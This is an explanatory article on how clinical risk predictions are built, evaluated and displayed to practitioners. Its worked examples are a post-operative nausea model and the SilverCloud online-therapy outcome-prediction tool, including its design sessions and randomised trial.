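# Explaining clinical risk predictions to practitioners: general guidance, case-specific reasons and control over the next step

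## What a clinical risk prediction says and what can be shown beside it

A clinical risk prediction is an estimate of the probability that a patient with certain recorded features will have a stated outcome within a stated time. The outcome may be bad, such as a heart attack in the next ten years, or good, such as a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. The estimate comes from a prediction model, which is a formula or computer program built from the records of earlier patients. Practitioners (doctors, nurses, therapists and anyone else who uses the estimate in care) often read it on the same screen as the rest of the patient's record.

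*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that found 263 prediction models in obstetrics, 363 for cardiovascular disease and 606 for covid-19. Only a very small proportion of prediction models have been formally studied to see whether using them improves patients' health, according to *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018). Whether a model improves patients' health depends partly on what the practitioner sees. The designers may show the probability alone, or add a note on how to read it, reasons why the patient's figure is high or low, or advice on what to do.

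Some writers use "prediction" only for future outcomes. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes it from diagnosis, where the disease is usually already present and the model helps detect it. The statistics are much the same for both, and one of the examples below is a diagnostic model.

### From patient records to the screen

Efthimiou and colleagues advise developers to define a model's target population, the outcome it predicts, the healthcare setting, its users and the decision it will inform before they build it. For example, Kappen and colleagues put a model into use at University Medical Center Utrecht that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Its target population is surgical patients, and anaesthetists use it to decide how many preventive anti-nausea drugs to give.

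*External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* defines a prediction's timing by a fixed moment (the index), a window before it from which the model may take information, and a window after it (the time-at-risk) in which the outcome counts. The time-at-risk may be ten years for heart disease but is much shorter for nausea after an operation, which starts soon after surgery if it occurs at all. The model must not use information recorded after the index, however well that information would have predicted the outcome.

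To fit the model, researchers take past patients whose outcomes they know, and a computer finds the weight for each feature that brings the predicted probabilities closest to what happened. The Utrecht model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It adds up the weights that apply to a patient and converts the total into a probability. Ms Hale, an invented patient, is 40, does not smoke, gets motion sickness, and is staying in hospital for lower abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic.

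| Feature | Weight | Ms Hale | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.12 | | 0.12 |
| Age, per year | −0.017 | 40 | −0.68 |
| Female | 0.36 | yes | 0.36 |
| Current smoker | −0.50 | no | 0 |
| Earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 |
| Abdominal or middle ear surgery | 0.48 | yes | 0.48 |
| Inhaled rather than intravenous anaesthetic | 0.35 | yes | 0.35 |
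| Going home the same day | −1.16 | no | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.23 |

The conversion formula is 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. For Ms Hale it gives about 0.77, or 77%.

That figure depends a good deal on choices made by the people who built the model, as well as on Ms Hale's own details. The weights in the table come from an updated version. An earlier version was based only on inpatients and had no term for day surgery. Its weights give Ms Hale a risk of 86%, assuming that her inhaled anaesthetic is isoflurane. If she had been going home the same day, the earlier version would still have given 86% and the updated one 52%.

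The inputs can also be unreliable. At Utrecht, the electronic record calculated the risk during the anaesthetic, when nobody could ask the patient anything. The type of operation often existed only as free text that the program could not use, so Kappen and colleagues had it estimate the type from other information, such as the surgical department. The 0.48 in Ms Hale's column might therefore rest on a guess, and a reader could not tell this from the "77%".

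The designers often choose a threshold, and before displaying the result, the program marks patients at or above it as "high risk" and the rest as "low risk".

### Measuring how good the predictions are

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the example of a model that predicts a 20% chance of residual tumour for testicular cancer patients. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of these patients should have residual tumour. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have the outcome than to patients who do not. It is usually measured with the c statistic, also known as the AUROC or AUC. A c statistic of 0.91 means that if one patient with the outcome and one without are picked at random, the patient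 with the outcome will have the higher probability in about 91 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

The remaining measures need a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through them with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. With a threshold of 10%, the 894 women in their data fall out like this:

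| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more ("high risk") | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Below 10% ("low risk") | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model marks high risk (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it marks low risk (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of high-risk patients who have the outcome (414 of 578, or 72%), and negative predictive value is the share of low-risk patients who do not have it (296 of 316, or 94%).

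A practitioner reading a prediction needs the predictive values, because sensitivity is calculated among patients who turn out to have cancer, and the practitioner doesn't yet know who they are. But predictive values depend on how common the outcome is. Nearly half of these women had a malignant tumour. In a clinic where only 5 in 100 did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 12%, so roughly seven out of eight "high risk" labels would be false alarms.

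A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. ADNEX ranked these women well, with a c statistic of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low, adding up to about 353 cancers when there were 434. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this affects treatment. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham model, discriminated almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776), but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and Framingham would select 206.

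Data on outcomes cannot determine the risk threshold for operating. The 2024 paper explains that operating at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A woman with a 20% risk is therefore "high risk" to some clinicians and "low risk" to others, even if they agree on all the facts.

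### Five things a display can contain

A practitioner who sees only a percentage has to work out alone what it rests on and what to do about it. Anything the designers add may reduce that work, but they may also claim more than the data behind the model can support, or make a judgement that belongs to the practitioner. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* lists common themes from earlier work, including the need for more context and for an understanding of the method behind a tool, and the view that the tool should not replace clinical judgement.

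The table runs from the content that says least to the content that says most, with wording made up for Ms Hale.

| Content | Wording |
|---|---|
| Number or label | "Risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery: 77% (high)." |
| General guidance | "This estimate uses seven recorded features. It takes no account of expected opioid use, which also affects the risk." |
| Case-specific reasons | "Features raising this patient's risk most: motion sickness, abdominal surgery." |
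| Interpretation of this patient's case | "Ms Hale will probably be sick because she is prone to motion sickness, and one preventive drug is unlikely to be enough for her." |
| Recommended action | "Give two preventive drugs." |

The 77% figure requires only that the model be well calibrated for patients like those at the hospital where the figure is shown. Calling that risk "high" also requires a threshold, which depends on someone's judgment of how many unnecessary doses are acceptable to spare one patient the predicted outcome.

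General guidance appears in the same words on every patient's screen, so the developers need to check it only once. Kappen and colleagues think it essential that users know which features a model contains and why. An anaesthetist who has read that the model leaves out opioids can raise her own risk estimate for a patient who will need a lot of them, but she has to do this herself in the middle of an operation.

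The reasons come straight from the table of weights and are arithmetically correct, but they depend on an unstated choice of baseline. The largest entry in Ms Hale's column is −0.68 for age. This makes her age look like the main thing protecting her, but only because the sum starts from age zero. With the same model and a 55-year-old patient as the baseline, being 40 adds about 0.26 to her total, so her age would be listed among the features that raise her risk.

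The interpretation goes beyond the arithmetic. "Because she is prone to motion sickness" turns a statistical association into a cause, and the seven weights contain no information about how Ms Hale would respond to one drug or two. The sentence might well be true, and an experienced anaesthetist might say it, but she would be drawing on her own knowledge and her assessment of Ms Hale. On a screen, next to a computed percentage, it would look as though the model had calculated it.

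A recommended action also has to come from outside the model. Kappen and colleagues took most of the recommendations they added to their display from international guidelines. They call a display that shows only the probability "assistive" and one that adds a recommendation "directive". The argument for a directive display is that probabilities take effort to use. Anaesthetists said this in interviews, and the effort was greatest for decisions they usually made by intuition. But the model does not account for a drug's benefits and risks for the individual patient. Some of these drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm or raise blood sugar, so "give two preventive drugs" may be poor advice for a patient with a heart condition whose risk is also 77%. The anaesthetist has to notice this, and a short instruction gives her little reason to check for it.

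### Explaining the model and explaining one result

People use the word "explanation" for things in both halves of that table. Mesinovic and colleagues define explainability as covering either a system's inner logic or its individual decisions, and note that researchers often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They use "interpretability" for how well one can account for a model's outputs by its input features, and "transparency" for openness about the whole system, including why and for whom it was built. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and standardising it is one of the aims of *Clinical XAI* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2026).

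A useful way to classify the text on a display is by whether it would change with the patient. General guidance describes how the model works for all patients, for example that it adds up seven weights and that going home the same day lowers the predicted risk more than any other yes-or-no feature. A case-specific explanation describes one output, and includes both the reasons for Ms Hale's 77% and any statement of what 77% means for her.

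A practitioner can understand how a model works in general without knowing the reasons for a particular prediction, and vice versa. An anaesthetist may understand the table of weights but not know that the program filled in her patient's type of operation with a guess. Or she may see the top two reasons for Ms Hale's prediction but never learn that the model leaves out opioids. With only seven weights, she could work out the reasons for one patient's prediction from the table by hand. A neural network may have millions of weights, and listing them would not explain Ms Hale's prediction, so developers use separate methods, such as feature attribution, which divides one patient's prediction among her recorded features.

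General text can fit unusual patients poorly. Designers can write separate text for them, or keep the general note and leave the rest to the practitioner. In *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues (2022) used only the general note in a tool for online therapy, and suggested no action.

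## A worked case: predicting improvement in online therapy

SilverCloud is an online platform for cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured psychological treatment in which people learn how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. Patients with depression or anxiety work through its modules in their own time. Every week or two, a supporter spends 10 to 15 minutes reviewing each patient's progress and usually writes them a message. In the English health service, supporters are usually psychological wellbeing practitioners, who are typically psychology graduates with further training in less intensive treatments.

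Patients regularly fill in two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for symptoms of depression (scored 0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (scored 0 to 21). Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Thieme and colleagues interviewed 15 supporters, who said they spend little time on scores that are gradually falling but look for a reason when scores stall or jump. After several weeks without improvement, they discuss the patient in a supervision meeting, where they may agree on a different or more intensive treatment.

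The designers wanted to help supporters act sooner. Just over half of patients with depression or anxiety respond to treatment, and earlier research suggested that patients who are doing badly benefit when their therapists get feedback on how treatment is going. The team also worked on a model that suggested which module to offer a patient next, but for the supporters' screen they chose a simpler output, the probability that the patient will have improved by the end of treatment.

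### A prediction after three questionnaires

The predicted outcome is reliable improvement, which means a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or at least 4 on the GAD-7 by the end of treatment. A smaller fall could be measurement error. SilverCloud makes a separate prediction for each questionnaire. Mr Lowe, an invented patient who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16, has to finish at 10 or lower to count as reliably improved on it. Because the prediction is of improvement, a low probability is the worrying result.

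Thieme and colleagues trained the models on the records of 46,313 patients who used SilverCloud's depression and anxiety programme between January 2015 and March 2019. (*Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*, the technical paper on the same work by Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), gives 45,876.) To protect privacy, they first removed demographic details and everything the patients had written. The final models use only the questionnaire scores and their timing. If Mr Lowe has just lost his job, his supporter may know this from his messages, but it can affect the models' predictions only through his scores.

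Each model is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to series of measurements. It processes the scores in order, updates a numerical summary of the series after each one, and converts that summary into a probability. Scores of 16, 14 and 13 can therefore give a different result from 13, 14 and 16, and every new questionnaire changes the prediction. Unlike the nausea model, these models are too complex for a supporter to trace a result by hand.

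Overall, the PHQ-9 model predicted correctly for 84% of patients and the GAD-7 model for 79%. Accuracy rose to about 87% for both once a patient had completed three questionnaires, and the designers decided to show no predictions before then.

The designers also had to choose which kind of error to avoid. If the model wrongly predicts that Mr Lowe will improve, his supporter may see no need for extra help, and he may go without it. If it wrongly predicts that he won't, he gets attention he doesn't need, or at worst an unnecessary move to more intensive care, but he still gets better. Clinicians told the designers that they would work harder for almost any patient with a poor prediction, whether or not it was correct. The designers therefore judged false reassurance to be the worse error.

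The researchers treated "will improve" as the positive result and set specificity at 95%, so of every 100 patients who will not reliably improve, the model wrongly predicts improvement for about 5. This lowered sensitivity to 66% for the PHQ-9 and 70% for the GAD-7, which means about a third of the patients who do improve are predicted not to. That is reasonable if a poor prediction leads to a phone call and a closer look, but much worse if supporters take it as a reason to give up.

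### Thirteen design sessions

The team drew five mock-ups and showed them to 13 supporters from Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, in one-hour video calls. Seven of them had also taken part in the earlier interviews.

| Mock-up | Content | Supporters' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A dial from a red "no" to a green "yes", with the model's certainty as a percentage | Very quick to read, but to one supporter the red "no" looked like a warning light in a car |
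| Table of outcomes | Words from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for reliable improvement and several other outcomes | Too wordy, and the labels too vague |
| Small bar with text | A bar with negative, uncertain and positive regions, an arrow and a short label | The favourite, though some wanted percentages added |
| Population comparison | A percentage for the patient, with an optional comparison with similar patients | Too complicated, though some liked seeing what lay behind the figure |
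| Dashboard | Percentages for all of a supporter's patients in one list | Clear, but potentially demoralising |

The percentages meant different things in different mock-ups. On the wheel, 98% was the model's certainty about a yes-or-no answer. In the population comparison, the percentage came with a progress bar showing how far the patient had moved towards the target. Being halfway to a 6-point fall is different from having a 50% chance of reaching it. Some supporters said they were unsure how to read the figures. One worried about getting stuck on the difference between 95% and 98%. Others found words harder to use than numbers, because they couldn't tell where "likely" ended and "very likely" began.

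Supporters thought a favorable prediction would reassure them that treatment was working. An unfavorable one would prompt them to ask the patient what was going wrong, switch from written to telephone reviews, add sessions, or argue in a supervision meeting for a different treatment. Several thought an unfavorable prediction would be most useful when it matched a suspicion they already had, because they could then point to data as well as intuition.

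Their main fear was how a run of poor predictions would affect them, and most worried that it would be seen as a judgement of their competence. One described seeing after three sessions that a patient was unlikely to improve, thinking "What's the point?", and waiting for the next supervision meeting instead of finding out what was wrong. *Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters* (Thieme, 2020) had already reported the same worry when four supporters gave their first reactions to the idea of outcome prediction. One of them called it a "double-edged sword" and doubted that many colleagues would put much effort into a patient they expected to engage poorly.

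Good predictions could also lead to over-reliance, where practitioners follow the output even when their own knowledge of the patient gives them good reason to overrule it. For example, one supporter in the design sessions imagined colleagues hurrying patients through treatment because they were going to recover anyway. Another said they would trust an accurate prediction over intuition unless there was a really good reason not to. Supporters thought over-reliance was most likely among novices, with complex cases, and early in treatment, when practitioners have the least knowledge of their own to rely on.

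These worries explain much of the hostility to the dashboard and the population comparison. Some supervisors liked the dashboard because it would show them which staff needed help. But the service already judged supporters by recovery rates, and one supporter said that seeing a list of low figures every day would be demotivating. The population comparison could also suggest that a supporter was to blame if a patient was doing worse than similar patients. One supporter also objected that telling people how they ought to be doing compared with others was contrary to the point of mental health care.

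Even so, some supporters thought the comparison gave them a rationale for the prediction. One found it more solid because it came from real people who had used the programme. Others wanted something more practical. One of them pointed out that knowing a patient has a 63% chance of improving doesn't help a supporter decide what to do.

### What the supporter sees

SilverCloud's design team based the real display on the small bar. For each questionnaire, five boxes show how likely the patient is to improve, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", shaded from grey to green, with no red. The percentage is in a drop-down menu. Both predictions appear on the patient's own page, alongside past scores and other review information, so a supporter sees them while reviewing that patient. A general explanation accompanies them.

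Some patients have no prediction because they haven't yet completed three questionnaires, or because their starting score is too low to fall by the 6 points on the PHQ-9 that count as reliable improvement. The designers also left out patients below caseness, the level at which symptoms count as a clinical problem (10 on the PHQ-9, 8 on the GAD-7). A patient who starts at 8 on the PHQ-9 could in theory improve reliably by finishing at 2 or lower, but the model will nearly always predict that she won't. Because the service already counts her score as within the recovered range, a display reading "very unlikely" would cause needless concern.

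Waiting for three questionnaires makes the predictions more accurate, but some patients drop out before the predictions arrive. Thieme and colleagues accept that the tool cannot help people who leave in the first two or three weeks, even though these people might have benefited most from an early warning.

Mild symptoms remained a problem even with these exclusions. In the version SilverCloud later tested in a trial, eligibility for a prediction depended on the patient's starting score. A patient who started at 11 on the PHQ-9 and came down to 7 would still get a prediction, but she would have to reach 5 to count as reliably improved, so a prediction of "unlikely" might mean only that she was already nearly well.

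The designers considered adding an explanation that patients with minimal to mild symptoms typically do not show significant improvement, and that the best outcome for them is to keep their symptoms low. They could have displayed this beside these patients' predictions, but decided to include it only in the general explanation. A supporter reads it there as a fact about the tool and has to decide whether it applies to the patient on the screen.

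They gave two reasons for this. First, supporters might learn to disregard predictions for everyone except the most severe cases. A supporter who has read several times that a poor prediction is nothing to worry about may stop looking at the predictions. Second, a fixed interpretation would restrict how supporters used the prediction in their own practice. Text triggered by the score alone would be the same for two patients who both score 7, even if one reached it after a steady fall and the other after a good month that is now coming to an end. The supporter may know from their messages which is which.

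The team also left the text general because they wanted to see how supporters would use predictions for unusual patients, including in unplanned ways. Telling supporters what such a prediction meant would have made this harder to observe. That aim is sensible for a first version of a tool, but it is a weaker reason to leave the text general once the tool is in routine use.

### Why there is no advice

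The designers applied similar reasoning to recommended actions. Mental health professionals often disagree about the best treatment for a particular patient, so there are no agreed right answers for training a model. A more specific output would also do more harm when it was wrong. If the display mistakenly shows "unlikely" for Mr Lowe, his supporter can look at his recent messages and conclude that he is doing fine. If it mistakenly recommends moving him to face-to-face therapy, it also gives her a wrong action to take. Thieme and colleagues wanted a person to remain responsible for interpreting each patient's circumstances and deciding what to do.

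They were also concerned about supporters' sense of agency, the feeling that their own judgement and actions make a difference. In interviews, supporters had said how much they enjoyed unlocking new modules for patients. Thieme suggested that if the software always proposed the best module, supporters might feel that it had taken over the part of the job where they contributed most. The team also worried that novices, who need practice in working out why a patient is stuck, would get less of it if a tool supplied the answer.

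The display does not give reasons for individual predictions either. Thieme and colleagues thought that showing the most predictive features could be useful, but they expected busy supporters to ignore the extra information or use up their limited time over-interpreting it. The supporters had asked for something they could understand at a glance, with more detail available on demand.

A display that leaves the interpretation to supporters relies on them to reflect, but they said that their work left little time for this and that under pressure they might take the prediction as a shortcut. The designers' answer was staff training and reminders that the prediction is only one piece of information, but reminders don't give supporters more time for each review.

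Some supporters wanted more practical help, but none of the five mock-ups recommended an action, so the design sessions could not establish whether the display should. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers, working on a tool for choosing antidepressants, argue for displays that suggest next steps. The choice to leave advice out was a considered judgement about risk and professional roles, but nobody had compared displays with and without advice in this service.

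The designers wrote that their display might not be the best one, especially for preventing over-trust, helping supporters to contest a prediction and guiding them towards a next step. They also wondered whether reliable improvement was too demanding a target, since a patient who gets somewhat better but misses the threshold counts as a failure. They had consulted no patients and only a small group of supporters from one trust, who had volunteered and may have been unusually keen on the technology.

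### The randomised trial

*Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (Hisler, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the tool that SilverCloud ran at the same trust in 2022. In it, 55 supporters were randomly assigned either to have the tool or to work as usual. Those with the tool also attended a training session, which used example cases to explain how the model worked, how accurate it was and how to interpret its results. The trainers told them not to share predictions with patients.

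The 2,394 patients reported in the abstract are everyone in the supporters' care. The main analysis covers fewer than half of them, the 1,034 for whom the tool could make a prediction, along with 51 supporters (26 with the tool and 25 without). In the tool group, the first prediction was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on at least one questionnaire for 62% of these eligible patients. The figure was 63% in the comparison group, where the researchers ran the model without showing anyone the results. The tool therefore flagged about six in ten eligible patients, which gives a busy supporter limited help in deciding who needs attention most.

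Patients whose supporters had the tool did no better overall. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of about half a point a week in both groups, and the groups also showed no statistically significant difference on the GAD-7 or in rates of reliable improvement. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect (0.16 standard deviations), so a large overall benefit is unlikely, though the trial could have missed a very small one.

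On average, patients in the tool group used about half an interactive exercise more than those in the comparison group, visited 11 more pages and completed 14 more activities, increases of roughly 7 to 10%. The number of sessions and the total time on the platform did not differ significantly.

Patients predicted to improve visited 25 more pages if their supporter had the tool, while patients predicted not to improve visited only 3 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These page counts do not fit the idea that supporters responded to a poor prediction by steering the patient towards more material.

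### The gain among patients predicted not to improve

The most encouraging clinical result comes from an exploratory analysis in which Hisler and colleagues compared patients whose first prediction was poor on either questionnaire with the rest. They estimated that patients with a poor prediction were "5% more likely" to improve reliably on the PHQ-9 if their supporter had the tool. They do not say whether this means 5 percentage points or a relative increase of 5%, but readers can check this against the published coefficients.

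Their model is a logistic regression, so it converts a total to a probability in the same way as the model for nausea after surgery. For a patient with a poor prediction and a supporter without the tool, the total at week 8 is −1.36 − 1.11 + 7 × (0.39 − 0.43) = −2.75, or about 6%. The multiplier is 7 because the series starts at week 1. The tool adds 0.08 + 7 × (0.17 − 0.09) = 0.64, which brings the total to −2.11, or about 11%, a gain of about 5 percentage points.

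The same coefficients also give estimates for the patients predicted to improve:

| First prediction | Supporter without the tool | Supporter with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Not expected to improve | 6% | 11% |
| Expected to improve | 80% | 69% |

These are estimates for a patient in the middle of each group. Averages for the whole groups would be less extreme, because patients varied widely.

The statistically significant result (p = 0.03) was that the gap between the two kinds of patient was narrower with the tool. Part of the narrowing comes from patients with poor predictions doing better (first row), and part from patients with good predictions doing worse (second row). The fall in the second row was not statistically significant on its own and may be chance. Hisler and colleagues give no separate test of the rise in the first row, so the p value does not apply to the 5-point gain alone.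 If the fall is real, it is consistent with supporters' fear that colleagues would ease off.

There are other reasons for caution. There was no similar pattern on the GAD-7 (p = 0.75) or in the size of the change in PHQ-9 scores. The researchers looked for a difference between the two kinds of patient on nine outcomes, four clinical and five about platform use, and found a difference on only two. With that many comparisons, an occasional p value of 0.03 is not very surprising. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *A deep learning probability model to deliver feedback-informed, internet-delivered psychotherapy* (2021), does not list this subgroup or platform use among the planned outcomes. It also gives a target of 96 supporters, far more than took part. Hisler and colleagues say that the PHQ-9 result needs replication.

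SilverCloud sponsored and funded the study, according to the trial's registration, and all eight authors worked for the company or its parent, Amwell, while it ran. These ties are a reason to give the clear null finding on the main question more weight than the paper's conclusion that the tool was "useful and beneficial", but they don't justify dismissing the results.

### What supporters said after using it

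Twelve weeks into the trial, supporters who had the tool answered a survey that covered many of the fears raised in the design sessions. In the averages below, higher numbers mean more agreement and 3 is roughly neutral.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Poor predictions were demotivating | 3.07 |
| A poor prediction meant there was nothing they could do | 2.19 |
| After a poor prediction, they would look more closely at the patient's profile | 3.89 |
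| After a poor prediction, they would feel motivated to think outside the box | 3.89 |
| After a good prediction, they would keep the level of support the same | 4.15 |
| After a good prediction, they would scale support down | 2.67 |
| The tool meant they needed to gather less information | 2.48 |

On average, these supporters did not report giving up on patients or neglecting those who were doing well. But their answers about scaling support down were fairly spread out, so some probably agreed that they would. About 59% said the tool led them to spend more time thinking about future sessions, and 41% said it led them to discuss cases more with a supervisor or mentor.

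Hisler and colleagues point out that supporters may be reluctant to admit spending less effort on any patient, and that people who join a trial of a feedback tool may already like such tools. About 90% of the supporters in the trial were experienced, meaning they had supported more than 40 SilverCloud patients, so the survey provides little evidence about novices, who had been the main worry about over-reliance. The survey also measures what supporters believe they do. Records of what they did, such as the length of reviews for patients with good and poor predictions, would be a better test, and the registration stated that the researchers would examine review length.

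None of this shows whether a general note was the right choice, because supporters in one group had the prediction, the five labels, the note and the training, while those in the other group had none of them. If patients in the tool group had done much better, the training or the prediction alone could have been responsible. The lack of an overall effect also does not show that the note failed. To test the note, researchers would have to give every supporter the same predictions and training and vary only the accompanying text. Some supporters would get no explanation, some a general one, and some one written for the individual patient. A further group could receive a suggested action.

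### Feedback that comes with a next step

An earlier trial, reported in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock, 2018), had a more favourable result. It tested outcome feedback in eight NHS trusts, with 2,233 patients and 77 therapists according to an economic analysis of the trial (Delgadillo, 2021). The prediction method was simpler than SilverCloud's. It compared each patient's scores with the course expected from earlier patients who had started treatment at the same severity. Hisler and colleagues describe the benefits as small, and greatest for patients who were not on track. Delgadillo and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported using such feedback in similar services.

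Several differences between the trials could explain their different results. Delgadillo's system not only showed a number but also alerted therapists to patients who were not responding and prompted them to identify and resolve the obstacles. Therapists in that earlier trial mostly spoke to their patients, in person or by telephone, while SilverCloud's supporters mostly wrote to theirs every two weeks or so. Hisler and colleagues suggest that a written message may give a supporter too little opportunity to act on a warning. They also found that less than 1% of the variation in patients' scores was between supporters, which leaves little room for a tool to improve scores by changing what supporters do. They cite a meta-analysis in which about 40% of the effects of such feedback were null or negative.

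Other researchers have tied the prediction to a change in treatment from the start. *Objectively measured cognitive function in insomnia patients with and without comorbid depression* describes a study of online therapy for insomnia in which therapists learned which patients were at significant risk of treatment failure and received a method for intensifying treatment and adapting it to those patients' needs. *Methodological choices and clinical usefulness for machine learning predictions of outcome* calls this approach an adaptive treatment strategy and cites evidence that it improves results in online therapy. Comparing the whole strategy with usual care doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the prediction and how much from the extra treatment. In this alternative to SilverCloud's design, a poor prediction leads to an agreed response and the therapist works out the details.

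*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes plans for a later trial of a machine-learning decision support tool in online cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial may add to this, but no results appear to have been published yet.

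## What a predicted probability says about one patient

Ms Hale's 77% risk of nausea after surgery describes a group. Out of every 100 patients with the same seven recorded features as hers, about 77 should have nausea. Statisticians write this as P(Y = 1 | X = x). Y is 1 for a patient who has nausea and 0 for one who doesn't. X stands for the recorded features, x for this patient's values, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". Any other 40-year-old woman with the same entries in her record would get the same probability as Ms Hale.

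She also belongs to many other groups, such as all surgical patients, women having abdominal surgery, and patients who will need a lot of opioids afterwards. Each group has its own frequency of nausea, and each frequency is correct for its group. Philosophers call the question of which group to use for a particular person the reference class problem.

One answer is to use the narrowest group available, but narrow groups contain few people. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) discusses data on 618 violent offenders whom assessors had scored with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and sorted into nine categories. Overall, 31% committed another violent act during the follow-up, including all nine men in the highest category. A man in that category belongs to one group with a frequency of 31% and another with a frequency of 100%,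 but nine people are far too few to justify telling a court that he is certain to reoffend. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to all nine categories, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of reoffending in the highest category was 76% to 89%.

The regression uses information from the other 609 offenders by assuming that risk rises smoothly from one category to the next. Medical prediction models need similar assumptions. The Utrecht researchers may never have seen a patient with exactly Ms Hale's features, and their model arrives at her predicted probability of 77% by assuming that the effects of those features can be added together. A group containing only Ms Hale would give them no frequency to use, because nobody knows her outcome until after the operation.

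A predicted probability for one patient is uncertain for several reasons. The developers had a limited number of patients to learn from. They could reasonably have chosen a different type of model or recorded different features. The outcome may also depend on things nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. More data reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, but they don't determine which features to use and can't remove chance from the outcome.

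### How often the PHQ-9 model would be wrong

Imrey and Dawid illustrate the uncertainty of an outcome with a coin toss. Everyone knows that the chance of tails is 50%, but nobody can predict the next toss. They point out that a model can predict outcomes accurately only if most people's risks are close to 0 or 1 and it can tell who is near 0 and who is near 1.

SilverCloud's published results make it possible to estimate how many patients would get a wrong prediction. For patients with at least three questionnaires, Thieme and colleagues report that the PHQ-9 model had an accuracy of 87.77%, a sensitivity of 66.1% and a specificity of 95%. These figures imply the share of patients who reliably improved. If that share is p, then 0.661p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.8777, which gives a p of about 0.25. For 1,000 patients, the arithmetic comes out like this:

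| | Improve | Do not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to improve | 165 | 38 | 203 |
| Predicted not to improve | 85 | 712 | 797 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

About 19% of the patients predicted to improve do not improve, and about 11% of those predicted not to improve do. If the model predicts that Mr Lowe will not improve, he is one of the 797 patients with that prediction. About 85 of them will improve anyway, and his supporter cannot tell from the prediction whether he is among them.

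These percentages depend on how many patients improve. A quarter is well below the "just over half" whom Thieme and colleagues expected to respond to treatment. One possible reason is that the data included patients whose starting scores were too low to fall by 6 points, and supporters don't see predictions for those patients. If half of the remaining patients improved, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same (in practice they would probably change too), the model would predict no improvement for about 645 patients in 1,000. About 170 of these, or 26%, would improve, so the prediction would be wrong more than twice as often as when a quarter of patients improve.

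These calculations use a single yes/no threshold, which the designers set high to avoid false reassurance. Supporters see five bands, and the threshold's error rates don't apply to any single band. The 797 patients include some with almost no chance of improving and others who narrowly missed the threshold.

### Redrawing the data

If the Utrecht researchers had happened to collect the records of different patients, the weights would have come out differently, and so would Ms Hale's 77%. Riley and Collins, in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, warn that many developers use datasets too small to give stable predictions. Developers can check this for an individual patient with a method called the bootstrap:

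1. Take the original dataset of, say, 1,000 patients and draw 1,000 from it at random, putting each patient back before the next draw. Some patients will come up two or three times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
2. Build the model again from the redrawn data, repeating every step that used the data, including any selection of features.
3. Enter Ms Hale's features into the new model and write down her probability.
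4. Do this several hundred times.
5. Put her probabilities in order and look at the spread. The middle 95% of them form an uncertainty interval.

If nearly all of her probabilities lie between 74% and 80%, the sample was large enough for a patient like her. If they range from 40% to 95%, another sample of the same size could easily have given her a very different probability. Even with the same model, the sample can be large enough for some patients but not for others. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, note that predictions are less certain for people with unusual combinations of features, because the developers had data on few such people.

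The researchers used a simulation, in which everyone's true risk is known, to show how sample size affects individual predictions. In the simulated population, one feature affected the outcome and ten others were unrelated to it. They built models from samples of between 50 and 5,000 people and compared the models' predictions for nine individuals, whose true risks ranged from 10% to 90%. With the smallest samples, the predictions for a single person could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. The spread narrowed as the samples grew.

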